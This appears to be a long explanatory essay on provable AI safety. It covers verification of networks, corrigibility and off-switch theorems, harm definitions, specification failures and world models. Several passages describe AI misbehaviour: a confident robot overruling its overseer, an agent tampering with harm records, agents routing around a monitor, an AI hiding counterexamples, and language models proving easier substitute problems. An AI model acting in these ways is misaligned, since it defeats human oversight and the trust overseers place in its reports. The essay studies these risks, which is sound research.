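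The tools' verdicts can also be wrong. Eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, returned at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The organisers want tools to back each claim of success with a proof that another program can check, but they call this a longer-term goal. The tools' methods also often assume exact arithmetic, although computers round numbers.

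### Language models

Work on language models themselves is at an early stage. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how attention heads in GPT-2 respond when the numbers that encode the input words change slightly. Earlier researchers had identified two heads that detect repeated names, and both appeared to do so on single sentences. Under a minute change to the encoding, one head kept its main target in all 60 test sentences, while the other kept it in only one. A proof that covers a range of nearby inputs can therefore expose a difference that checking single inputs misses.

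The neighbourhoods are very small, however. Zhang and colleagues report that their typical change is 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest different word. A neighbourhood of that size contains no text except the original sentence, so the certificate doesn't show how the head behaves on any other sentence. Their bounds across many layers also rest partly on sampled estimates, which they multiply by a safety factor. These estimates may be accurate, but they come from tests, so the bounds are not fully proven. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, each case took about 45 minutes. They certified 41% of the cases, whereas random sampling and deliberate attacks had found no violation in 91%.

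Ladner and Althoff verify one layer at a time, because current verifiers do not scale to a full language model. They would like to chain the layers together by showing that every output one layer can produce lies within the set of inputs for which the next layer is verified. For the sixth layer of GPT-2, the verified set was about five times too small. They also found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word 21% of the time. GPT-2 is therefore not robust to synonyms, and better tools could not prove that it is.

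### Compact proofs

A local robustness proof covers only inputs close to one particular input. An AI that acts in the world will meet inputs that nobody chose beforehand, so a useful guarantee would have to cover all of them. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove such a guarantee in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* by first working out how a network does its job.

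"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" reports on 151 very small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can run a network on every one. This brute-force proof showed that the networks were right 99.92% of the time on average, and it took about 140 trillion arithmetic operations per network. Inside the networks, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and the networks copy whichever gets the most. A proof that used some of this structure needed only about 34 million operations and guaranteed 95% accuracy. Proofs that relied on more of the explanation took about 2 million operations, but none guaranteed more than 70% accuracy, and one variant guaranteed practically nothing.

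The loss of accuracy came from the parts of the network that the explanation didn't cover. These looked like noise and did little harm in practice, but a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues call this problem "compounding structureless errors". It grows with every component added, so it is worse in networks with dozens of layers.

Later researchers have mostly used the method for something more modest. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which names follow-up papers by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025), presents compact proofs as a way to score explanations, because a better understanding of a network allows a shorter proof and a tighter bound. This is useful to people who study networks, but it falls short of the original hope of proving things about large and capable models.

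### The off-switch game

Provable alignment avoids the scaling problem by leaving out the network and describing an agent only by its goals and knowledge. Many of its theorems grew out of *assistance games*, in which a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows, so the robot has to infer it from the person's behavior.

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell used this idea to study whether a robot would let people switch it off. The robot has a plan but does not know its value to the person, U. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or wait and let the person decide. If the person allows the plan exactly when U is positive, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than either alternative. A robot that is unsure what people want therefore has a reason to let them switch it off. For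 example, suppose the robot gives its plan a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting is worth 2 on average, while waiting is worth 6 because the person blocks the plan when it is worth −10.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the person judges the plan correctly. Let p be the robot's estimate of the chance that its plan is good, and let e be the chance that the person decides wrongly. With payoffs of +10 and −10, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10(p − e). Waiting is better only if e < 1 − p, meaning the person is wrong less often than the robot expects its own plan to be bad. A robot that is 60% sure will defer to someone who errs a third of the time. At 99%, it will overrule someone who errs 2% of the time, even if its 99% estimate is badly mistaken. An advanced AI is likely to be confident about plans that people struggle to judge,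 which is the worst case for this theorem.

The game becomes more complicated when neither the person nor the robot sees everything. Garber and colleagues (2025) found that giving the person more information can make the robot less inclined to wait, because the request for permission itself conveys information. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) builds on their version of the game.

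### Theorems about corrigible agents

Another approach is to build in deference that doesn't depend on the robot's doubts. AI safety researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) presents a safety layer for agents of any ability and proves that it works in "non-hostile universes". The proof excludes hostile universes, which may contain forces strong enough to break the layer.

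Nayebi starts from five criteria that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. The agent must shut down when asked, not stop people from asking, not bring about its own shutdown, build only sub-agents that obey the same rules, and otherwise do its job. He first proves that an agent maximising a single reward cannot meet all five in every setting where it can tamper with its reward and some catastrophes mistakenly earn a positive reward. So he splits the reward into five parts, weighted in strict order of priority, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task.

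Suppose the weights are 100, 50, 20, 10 and 1, and the task reward stays between −1 and 1. An agent that acts without permission moves from +1 to −1 on the first part and loses 200 points. The most it can win back through lies, irreversible effects and the task is 40 + 10 + 2, or 52. So in a single round the best policy is always to wait for permission, however poor the person's judgement is. In that respect the theorem improves on the off-switch game. It doesn't guarantee a good outcome, and Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can do harm on balance. To show that his own design benefits people on average, he assumes a vigilant overseer who switches the agent off whenever the plan looks worse than stopping.

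Real agents learn their rewards imperfectly. Nayebi proves that the probability of failure in one round is at most C × ε, where ε is the planning error plus four times the error in the learned reward, and C depends on the gaps between the weights. With the weights above, C is about 0.17 at best. For the bound to guarantee a failure probability under 1%, the learned reward must be accurate to about 0.015 points, on a scale where the first part alone can shift the total by 200.

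This accuracy is the assumption most likely to fail. The paper's abstract describes the error as a mean squared error, which is an average, but the theorem assumes a limit on the largest error over every possible history. Testing cannot establish that limit, because a reward that is right in a million tests may still be wrong in a situation that a capable agent would seek out.

The version for many rounds has a stricter condition, which depends on the discount factor γ, or how much the agent values reward in the next round compared with reward now. Each of three safety margins must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by its largest possible reward. The smallest margin is less than the fourth weight, and the sum is more than four times the fourth weight, so the condition can hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, which means that γ is below 1/9. Such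 an agent gives very little weight to reward two rounds ahead. No choice of weights can satisfy the condition as γ approaches 1, although Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights there. The bound also loosens quickly. With γ at 0.1, it is multiplied by about ten for every extra round, and after ten rounds that factor exceeds a billion. The single-round theorem is sound and clear, but there is not yet such a guarantee for an agent that makes long plans.

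### A cautious predictor

Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the guaranteed-safe AI proposal, has also worked on a guarantee that doesn't need a hand-written model of the world. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), the AI keeps many theories about how the world works and gives each a probability, which it updates as evidence arrives. The AI estimates how likely an action is to cause harm before the action goes ahead. Four of the seven researchers, including Bengio, list an affiliation with LawZero, a research organisation in Montreal.

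The predictor multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm that the theory predicts, then uses the chance of harm from the theory with the largest product. This favors theories that are both plausible and alarming. Suppose theory A has a probability of 70% and predicts a 1% chance of harm, B has 20% and predicts 30%, and C has 10% and predicts 90%. The products are 0.007, 0.06 and 0.09, so the predictor uses C's figure and treats the risk as 90%, although the probability-weighted average is about 16%. If more evidence raised A to 98% and left B and C with 1.5% and 0.5%, A would have the largest product and the figure would fall to 1%.

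Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the chosen figure is at least as high as the true chance of harm. As evidence accumulates, the true theory becomes more probable than any other. After that, another theory can have a higher product of probability and predicted harm only if it predicts more harm than the true theory does.

The version just described assumes that observations are independent draws from one fixed source, which is rarely true of an agent's life. Another version covers other kinds of data, but it holds only with some probability. In the simpler version, the AI is certain to have "enough data" eventually, but the theorem gives no general way to tell whether it has enough yet. The assumption most likely to fail is that the list includes the true theory and gives it a probability above zero. If it doesn't, the evidence favours whichever theory fits the data best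 overall, and that theory can be excellent on everyday events and wrong about a rare catastrophe. The AI also needs good estimates of all these probabilities. The paper also discusses the problem that an agent might tamper with the record of harm so that harm goes unrecorded.

The predictor can report a risk of 0 only if every theory that it has not completely ruled out gives harm a probability of 0. A predictor that considers a wide range of theories will therefore almost never satisfy a literal-zero rule.

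### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some people conclude from theorems in logic and computer science that proofs of AI safety are impossible in principle. *Pandora's Toolbox* proves one of many related theorems, that no algorithm can block every dangerous program and allow all the others.

A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 shows that no program can decide, for every program it receives, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. It builds on Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell in every case whether another program will ever stop. The same reasoning applies to safety, because for any program P one can build an agent that runs P and does something catastrophic if P stops. The agent is dangerous exactly when P stops, so a perfect detector of dangerous agents could also tell whether any program stops,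 which Turing showed is impossible. Nayebi proves in this way that no procedure can decide, for every agent, whether it will ever stop being corrigible.

The theorem rules out a single method that is right about all agents over unlimited time. It does not rule out a method that sometimes returns "don't know", or one that looks ahead only a fixed number of steps. Nayebi calls the second case a "decidable island" and argues that a randomised check can settle safety there quickly. He defines safety within those steps as a probability of harm of exactly 0. But his check uses statistical queries with noise added to protect privacy, and such noisy answers cannot distinguish 0 from one in a trillion, so the check can support a claim of low risk but not of zero risk.

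*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) gives a newer argument based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A million random digits have high complexity, while a million zeros have low complexity. The paper encodes each act of an AI as a string x and proves that a sound formal system cannot prove the statement "x complies with the policy and x has complexity above n" for any x, once n is large enough for that system. Otherwise a program shorter than n could search through all proofs until it found one of such a statement and print its x, contradicting the claim that x has complexity above n.

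The theorem is correct, but it doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant acts of high complexity. The theorem concerns compliance and complexity together, and the part that nobody can prove is the complexity. Suppose a policy requires the output to be an even number, and the output is a million random digits ending in 4. Nobody can prove that the string has high complexity, but its last digit shows that the number is even. A verifier that checks the last digit can therefore certify every compliant output, however complex. Many safety rules are similarly easy to check, such as the infusion pump's limit on the total dose. The paper sensibly recommends that each output carry its own proof, but a fixed checker would have to accept those proofs, which Hasan's conclusion rules out.

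*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no system can be safe, trusted and general at once. The result depends on the paper's definitions. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is general if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

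The proof builds a program G that asks the system whether G always stops. If the system answers yes, G runs forever, and if it gives any other answer, G stops. A safe system cannot answer yes, because that answer would be false. So G always stops, and anyone who trusts the system can work this out in a few lines. The system is therefore not general, because a human can solve a problem that it cannot. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning and for finding paths through networks, and for systems that give well-calibrated probabilities instead of definite answers.

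A system that satisfies the first two conditions has to stay silent on some specially constructed questions. This limits its abilities but endangers nobody. The theorem does not show that a capable system must cause harm, since "safe" here concerns false statements, not catastrophes. Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser definitions, which could still be useful in practice, may allow all three properties together.

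### Building only what one can verify

These theorems cover every possible program, or every question put to a system, but an engineer doesn't have to deal with every possible program. Rice's theorem applies to infusion pump software as a class, yet the proof about the simple pump took one paragraph because somebody had written its software to make the proof easy. Designers can likewise build only AI systems they know how to verify and refuse to run the rest. They can limit the number of steps, keep the structure simple, or train a network with the verifier in mind. Ladner and Althoff trained small networks this way to stand in for parts of GPT-2 and help people interpret it. The training reduced the proven limit on how far a stand-in could differ from the original by about 90%.

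Requiring proof, like using a gatekeeper, means turning away some safe systems. The 2026 contest gives a rough idea of how many. One set of problems uses image classifiers trained specially for verification. The standard network for small changes to the picture labels 83.5% of 10,000 test pictures correctly, whereas ordinary networks label well over 90% of the same pictures correctly. For 66% of the pictures, the label is correct and a proof shows that it will stay correct under those changes. Some of the 17.5-point gap between correct and proven labels comes from pictures that an attacker could exploit. But for 658 of the 10,000 pictures, the best verifier ran for 1,000 seconds without an answer, and a rule that required proof would reject all of them, including the safe ones. For changes four times as large, the share of correct and proven labels drops to 35%.

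Refusal is a bigger problem when an AI has to complete a whole task. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of agents built on language models and found no system that gives formal guarantees about a complete plan. In one study, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. That is a single study in a narrow field, and Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very weak. Agents designed from the start to work within such limits might do much better.

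Nayebi considers restricting AI to verifiable agents but thinks people are unlikely to accept this, so he turns to probabilistic guarantees and layers of oversight instead. His doubt is about what people will choose, which a theorem can't settle. A law could impose the restriction, but it would come close to a ban if nearly every useful system fell outside the verifiable class.

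## The safety specification: whether the thing proved is the thing wanted

Whether a proof concerns the outputs that pass a gate or the AI itself, it shows that some formula holds, and people have to choose the formula. The island's power grid shows how they would write one. The author picks a quantity that the world model contains, such as the battery's charge B(t) at the end of hour t. She sets a condition on it, then a period over which it must hold, and, if the model includes probabilities, a limit on how often it may fail:

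P(B(t) < 50 MWh for at least one hour t from 1 to 8,760) ≤ 1/10,000.

Engineers routinely write such formulas for robots, drones and medical devices. Dalrymple and colleagues expect difficulty when an AI works in an open-ended setting, such as a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on facts about the user's life that no short formula covers. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

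### Omitted harms, stand-ins and empty proofs

The simplest failure is to leave a harm out. The islanders' formula mentions only the battery. If the gas plant's cooling water runs into a bay where they farm oysters, a controller could run the plant at full power through a hot August and kill the oysters, with a valid certificate for every hour. (Published software has the same problem: one bug in a compression library proved correct in Lean came from a missing specification, according to an account quoted at jmason.ie (2026).)

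A specification can also name a stand-in, something easy to measure that usually goes along with the harm. The islanders want no house to lose power. Their electricity meters report outages by radio, so their rule is "no meter reports an outage". Suppose the controller has 10,000 possible plans for a winter evening, and 100 of them would black out a street. The meters would report 99 of these blackouts, but the last would also cut power to the radio mast that relays the reports, so none would get out. The rule accepts 9,901 plans, only one of which is bad, and picking among them at random would black out a street about once in 10,000 evenings. But the controller picks the accepted plan that burns the least gas, and leaving a street without power saves gas, so it may well choose the bad plan every evening.

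This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart introduced in 1975. Its popular form is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate when the AI is good at planning. They also want specifications that can be satisfied completely, so that the AI has no reason to keep optimizing the measure. That helps less when the AI also has another goal. The island's controller, for example, satisfies the outage rule and then uses whatever freedom the rule leaves to save gas.

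The last kind of failure is a correct proof of a specification that is too weak. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that a language model wrote for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and the result to contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong". But a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list contains no wrong elements and no duplicates. The specification should also have required every common element to appear in the result.

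An overly strict specification can have the same effect. If the islanders demanded a full reserve no matter what broke down, no controller would pass. An assumption that nothing can meet is harder to spot. Suppose somebody swaps two numbers in the world model, so that demand must be at least 100 MW and at most 80 MW, which is impossible. The theorem "if demand is in this range, the battery keeps its reserve" then has no case in which it could fail. It is true of every plan, including one that switches the gas plant off, and a proof checker would correctly accept it.

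### "No human is harmed"

The islanders might try to avoid all this with a broader rule, that the AI harms no human. The philosopher Ben Bradley called the notion of harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and advised replacing it. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, tried to define it exactly. They describe a situation by a set of variables and equations that determine how each variable depends on the others. One variable is the outcome for a person, with a utility between 0 and 1, and the modeller also sets a default utility d. An action harms the person if

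1. the utility of the outcome is below d, and
2. there is an alternative action such that the action taken, rather than the alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

To test whether one thing caused another, one asks what would have happened under the alternative, and one may hold some other facts fixed as they actually were.

In their main example, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead and is on course to hit it in 8 seconds. Bob, the driver, would need 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence and Bob is hurt. If no injury has a utility of 1, the injury at the fence 0.5 and a collision 0, and the default utility d is 1, then Bob's utility is below the default. The alternative is driving straight on, with the fact that Bob did not hit the stationary car held fixed. He would then have been unhurt, so steering into the fence harmed him.

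That seems unfair, since driving straight on would really have been worse. Beckers and colleagues add *strict harm*, which also requires that the person would have done at least as well under the alternative, with nothing held fixed. Steering into the fence was not strict harm compared with driving on, but driving on would have been. So a specification that forbids all harm leaves the car with no permitted action, while one that forbids only strict harm allows it to steer into the fence. Bob then objects that the car should have alerted him, because he could have swerved into the oncoming lane and back. If the modeller adds that option and believes him, steering into the fence becomes strict harm. Beckers and colleagues don't settle who is right.

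Someone also has to choose the default. They ask whether a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter, and answer that he does in the United States, where waiters can expect a tip, but not in much of Europe. They give no general recipe for choosing the default and count this flexibility as an advantage. It may be one in a philosophical account, but in a specification somebody has to pick the number before the proof can start.

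*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) measures harm by comparing the outcome with what would have happened under a default action, which can be doing nothing. Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20% by an allergic reaction. Half of those it kills, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered without treatment, whereas the first treatment kills nobody. A rule of zero harm compared with doing nothing would ban the second treatment even if it were the only one available, although it raises survival from 50% to 80%.

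In the current thesis of the Safeguarded AI programme, Ammann still uses doing nothing as the baseline, and one example of a specification limits the probability of harm relative to it. The second treatment has a 10% chance of harming any given person, but it lowers the chance of death across the whole population by 30 percentage points. A specification therefore has to state whether it compares outcomes for each person or for the population.

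With more than two options, the comparisons can go round in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, invent three ways of handling latent tuberculosis:

| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die within a year, 5/6 keep the latent infection |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 cured with side effects, 1/2 left with extensively drug-resistant infection |
| Weak antibiotics | 1/6 cured without side effects, 5/6 left with a less resistant infection |

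At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics. An AI allowed to replace the current treatment whenever the new one helped at least as many patients as it harmed could switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and end up with a treatment that harms more patients than it helps compared with no treatment. A rule against harming any patient would prevent this cycle, but it would reject both antibiotics.

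Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utilities, which always gives a consistent ranking. With their illustrative scores, the three options tie. But averages let one patient's cure make up for another's resistant infection, which many people who ask for a guarantee against harm want to prevent.

The example also counts only deaths within one year, and the untreated survivors still carry an infection that may kill some of them later. A time limit of ten years could change the ranking, and with no limit the specification would have to cover the consequences of every action forever.

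### Where the definitions and ordinary judgement part

Richens and colleagues describe a case that the definition of Beckers and colleagues handles badly. Bob has one dollar. Alice hacks his credit card and steals some money, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him the same amount. If the default is one dollar, the obvious choice, Bob does not end up below it, so the definition implies that Alice has not harmed him, though most people would say that she has. An AI whose safety specification used this definition could steal from people whenever it expected somebody else to compensate them.

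Under the definition, behavior can also count as harmful when most people would see no harm. Suppose an officer watches one of his soldiers drowning. One enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will kill him if the officer doesn't. The officer doesn't attempt a rescue, and the second sharpshooter fires. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have saved the soldier. By the definition, then, the officer harmed the soldier, even though he could not have saved him.

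Beckers and colleagues respond with a counterexample in which a doctor gives the standard medicine and the patient has a rare, terrible reaction. If the default action is to follow the standard, there is no harm under Richens and colleagues' definition, because the doctor did exactly that. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline for comparison, and that anyone can choose another. That is fair, but the result again depends on whoever chooses the default. Both definitions are precise enough to use in a proof. The proof would show that nobody suffers harm in the chosen technical sense, and in the first case the thief would pass.

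Definitions of harm are also hard to apply at scale. Beckers and colleagues show that deciding whether harm has occurred is intractable in general, but expect this to matter little because the models will be small. Richens and colleagues doubt this, since even their simple model of drug doses has a continuous range of doses and outcomes. A model of everyone an advanced AI might affect would not be small either. Both definitions also cover harm to only one person. Beckers and colleagues argue that adding up individual harms, weighted by probability, is not always appropriate, and develop alternatives in *Quantifying Harm* (2022).

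### Harms nobody has thought of

Some properties are much easier to write down. A program is memory-safe if it never reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. For a list of n entries numbered from 0, that means every access to entry i satisfies 0 ≤ i < n. A power limit on the island's gas plant requires its output to stay at or below 80 MW. Both rules use only quantities that engineers can define exactly, and everyone can agree on whether an event breaks them. According to the software newsletter *Computer Things*, programmers often run into properties they can't express when they deal with human or business concepts.

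"No catastrophe" is a concept of that sort, and it also covers an open-ended list of harms. Someone could write formulas that rule out pandemics, wars and famines, but nobody could tell when the list was complete. Refrigerator makers adopted chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 because they were neither flammable nor poisonous. A proof of both properties would have been correct, but nobody at the time would have listed damage to the ozone layer as a harm to rule out.

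A finite specification can cover unforeseen harms by naming an effect and leaving the causes open. "The world's population never falls by more than 1% in a year" forbids mass death by virus, by famine and by any method that nobody has imagined. Whoever writes the specification doesn't have to foresee the cause, but the world model must still contain it, or the verifier will find nothing wrong. The rule also misses catastrophes in which everyone survives, such as a permanent loss of control. "People remain in control" would need a stand-in, perhaps that a committee can always switch the AI off, but a committee that approves whatever the AI recommends would satisfy it.

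A specification can instead limit the AI's outputs. An AI that can only send the gas plant a number between 0 and 80 has very few ways to cause harm, including harms that nobody has thought of. It could still do damage, because the numbers control a power station. This protection weakens as the AI becomes more useful. An AI that is allowed to write emails, computer code or laboratory instructions could cause nearly any harm through them.

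The broadest rule forbids anything that wise, well-informed people would call a catastrophe. Dalrymple and colleagues mention defining harm in this way. The rule covers everything when stated in words, but a proof needs a mathematical model of what those people would say. Nobody can write that model by hand, so a neural network would have to learn it from examples. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that most sources of data, even in unlimited quantities, fit many different sets of preferences, and that people typically cannot interpret what the network has learned. The learned model is then another stand-in for wise judgement and is subject to Goodhart's law.

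A finite specification might cover every catastrophe, but nobody can prove that it does. A proof would need a formal definition of catastrophe to check the specification against, and that definition would be another specification, open to the same doubt. A literal zero-risk standard would therefore still leave at least one claim that people can only judge to be likely. A proof-of-property rule avoids this problem because the law names the property to be proved, although lawmakers can overlook a harm as easily as engineers can.

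### Evidence that specifications are the weak point

In January 2012 Matthias Schmalz asked the users of Isabelle, a widely used proof assistant, how much its soundness mattered in practice. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, replied that he had never seen a piece of work spoilt by soundness bugs in a theorem prover, but had seen many "spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties". This is one expert's experience, and he had an interest in the reputation of provers, but he had also seen a great many proofs.

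Experts who verify software still test it for this reason. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) asked Gerwin Klein about seL4, an operating-system kernel whose functions are all verified. A kernel is the core program that controls a computer's hardware. Klein's list of remaining tests includes some for verified code, which check that the kernel's interface to other programs is what its designers intended.

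A specification may also contain a mistake. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports that in libcrux, a verified library of encryption code from the company Cryspen, the mathematical specification for one step of an encryption method had the wrong rounding constant, so the proofs were about the wrong calculation. Symbolic Software was in a bitter dispute with Cryspen at the time, but a wrong constant is easy to check. On the same day, Bhargavan's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), published on Cryspen's website, discussed the need to state exactly what the company verifies, against which specifications and on what assumptions.

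AI makes the problem more pressing because, as Ammann expects, people will rely mainly on the specifications once proofs become easy to produce. Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the *intent gap*. Asked to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program could return 1, 2, 3, 4 or, if the user wanted every repeated number removed, 1, 3, 4. Either version is easy to prove correct, but only the user knows which one is right. Lahiri proposes *intent formalisation*, in which AI translates informal requests into specifications that a machine can check.

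Language models have not been good at translating ordinary language into formal rules. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A grammar check would miss most of the errors, because models are much better at producing grammatically valid formulas than correct ones. That is a single benchmark, and newer models may do considerably better. But even a translator that was right 99% of the time would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one rule wrong in a set of 100, if its errors were independent.

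Other errors make the proof easier. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that language models sometimes replace a problem with one that is easier to prove, without showing that the two are equivalent. Developers encourage this when they reward a model for every proof the checker accepts, even if it proves something other than what they wanted.

### Four repairs

A specification can forbid more than it needs to. The islanders don't have to define harm to oysters if they forbid the plant to warm the bay by more than half a degree. Dalrymple and colleagues describe such conservative rules as sufficient for safety without being necessary. In an extreme version, the AI must have no incentive to influence the outside world. These rules make the AI less useful, and whether the half-degree limit is sufficient still depends on facts about oysters. The limit also does nothing about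 chlorine in the cooling water. Where every option does some harm, as with Bob's car, a stricter rule only forbids them all.

Another way to reduce the chance of missing a danger is to require the system to meet several specifications at once. If each of three specifications has a one-in-ten chance of missing a given danger, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is one in a thousand. If they all miss the same dangers because their authors share a blind spot, the chance stays at one in ten. For example, three teams of refrigerator engineers in 1930 would all have left out damage to the ozone layer, because nobody yet knew that refrigerants could cause it. Each extra specification also makes the system refuse more actions unnecessarily.

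AI can look for the mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to criticise specifications and to find cases where two candidates disagree. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that does something similar for small programs. It generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they differ and has the user say which output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with the tool. Lahiri also describes an automatic check that slightly changes a correct output and tests whether the specification rejects it. This finds weak specifications such as the one that accepted an empty list.

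These results come from short, self-contained programming problems, where a user can see at once which output is right. Few people could judge as easily between two futures for the world's food supply. The tool relies on differences between the candidates, so it will not reveal a harm that all of them omit. If an AI produces the counterexamples and has something to hide, it could also leave out the ones that matter.

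Finally, engineers can specify the whole system instead of each part. Nobody can write a formula for what a pedestrian looks like, so nobody can state exactly when a car's vision network is correct. It is much easier to require that the car always stay further from any obstacle than its braking distance. This idea, which Dalrymple and colleagues take from earlier work by Sanjit Seshia and others, works well for machines with a clear boundary. For "no catastrophe", the system would have to include everything the AI can affect. Even for the car, the formula is about the actual distance to a pedestrian, but the car has only its sensor readings, so the proof must also describe how those readings relate to the distance.

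## The world model: whether the proof describes the real world

Proving that a car obeys a rule about braking distance requires a mathematical description of roads, brakes and pedestrians. Any proof about outcomes likewise needs such a description, called a world model, because a proof's conclusions follow only from its stated premises.

Let M be the set of all courses of events that the world model allows, and W the set of all that could really happen. The proof shows that every course of events in M is safe. To conclude that the world is safe, one also needs

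every course of events in W is in M.

No proof can establish that the real world, W, never does anything outside the model, M, because W has no formal definition. A formal definition of W would be a second model, and the same question would arise about it. People can only collect evidence by watching whether the world ever does something outside M. One such event would refute the claim, but it would remain unproven after any number of years without one.

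The line does not require the model to be accurate. M may include any number of possibilities that never happen, as the island's model did when it allowed every level of wind power between 20 and 50 MW without assigning them probabilities. Including too many possibilities makes the AI's behaviour wasteful, but that is less serious than omitting one that does happen, which can be fatal.

### The moonrise of 1960

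On 5 October 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar was detecting its own signals reflected off the moon, which had just risen. The people who assessed the threat didn't believe the report because the system was new, international tension was not especially high, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York.

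In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) told this story to a symposium on accidental nuclear war. Borning (1987) notes that the American early-warning system mistakenly reported Soviet missiles on several occasions. In one case Smith describes, an operator had loaded a training tape of a simulated attack onto a computer that then took over from the main one.

Smith argued that a proof that the software was correct would not have helped at Thule. The designers had not thought of the moon when they wrote the program, so they would not have thought of it when they wrote the specification, and a proof that the program matched the specification would still have succeeded. Logicians have a precise theory of how a program relates to a model, but Smith pointed out that nobody has a theory of how a model relates to the world. He wanted computer scientists to call such proofs "relative consistency"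 proofs instead of "correctness" proofs.

People leave things out of models on purpose, because nobody could reason about everything at once. Smith gives the everyday example of a traffic light that detects vehicles by their metal. Bicycles contain too little metal to trigger it. He also once saw a tractor stranded halfway across a junction when the lights changed, because it was slower than the designers had assumed.

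Simulations do not settle whether a model matches the real world, since engineers build the simulator from a model too. Smith thought that confidence in a system comes mainly from long use in its real setting, with room for failure. Neither the missile shield that the United States was then planning nor a safeguard against human extinction could ever be tested that way.

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist who works on accidents, thought that Smith had gone too far. His *Limiting Program Verification* (1996) contrasts a model aircraft in a wind tunnel, which resembles the real one only in some ways, with the number five as a description of a bowl of five oranges. The number leaves out nearly everything about the oranges but is exactly right about how many there are. Similarly, the pump's running total can be exactly right about the doses the software has commanded, whereas the well-mixed container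 in the vancomycin proof only approximates a patient.

Ladkin also denied that human operators make proof impossible. An engineer can prove that *if* the pilot follows the manual, the aircraft behaves in a certain way, and researchers have written parts of the Airbus A320's crew manual as formal rules. He conceded that ensuring the pilot follows the manual is harder. He is right that some descriptions of the world are exact, but the Thule station needed a complete list of the things in the sky that reflect radar, and his example of counting oranges does not show that such a list is possible.

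### Five objections

In 2024 a critic of guaranteed-safe AI raised five objections, most of which develop Smith's point.

A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of a system, so it can miss failures in the physical system. NASA's engineers used a tool called PropCheck to show that the landing software of the Mars rover Perseverance would not fail because of its own bugs. Their proof did not cover the physical landing, or even a short circuit in the computer. Roughly half of all missions to Mars have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk to programming and software. Eliminating only that software risk would lower a 50% chance of failure to about 40%. A modern lander probably has better odds than the historical average, but the proof still doesn't cover most of what can go wrong.

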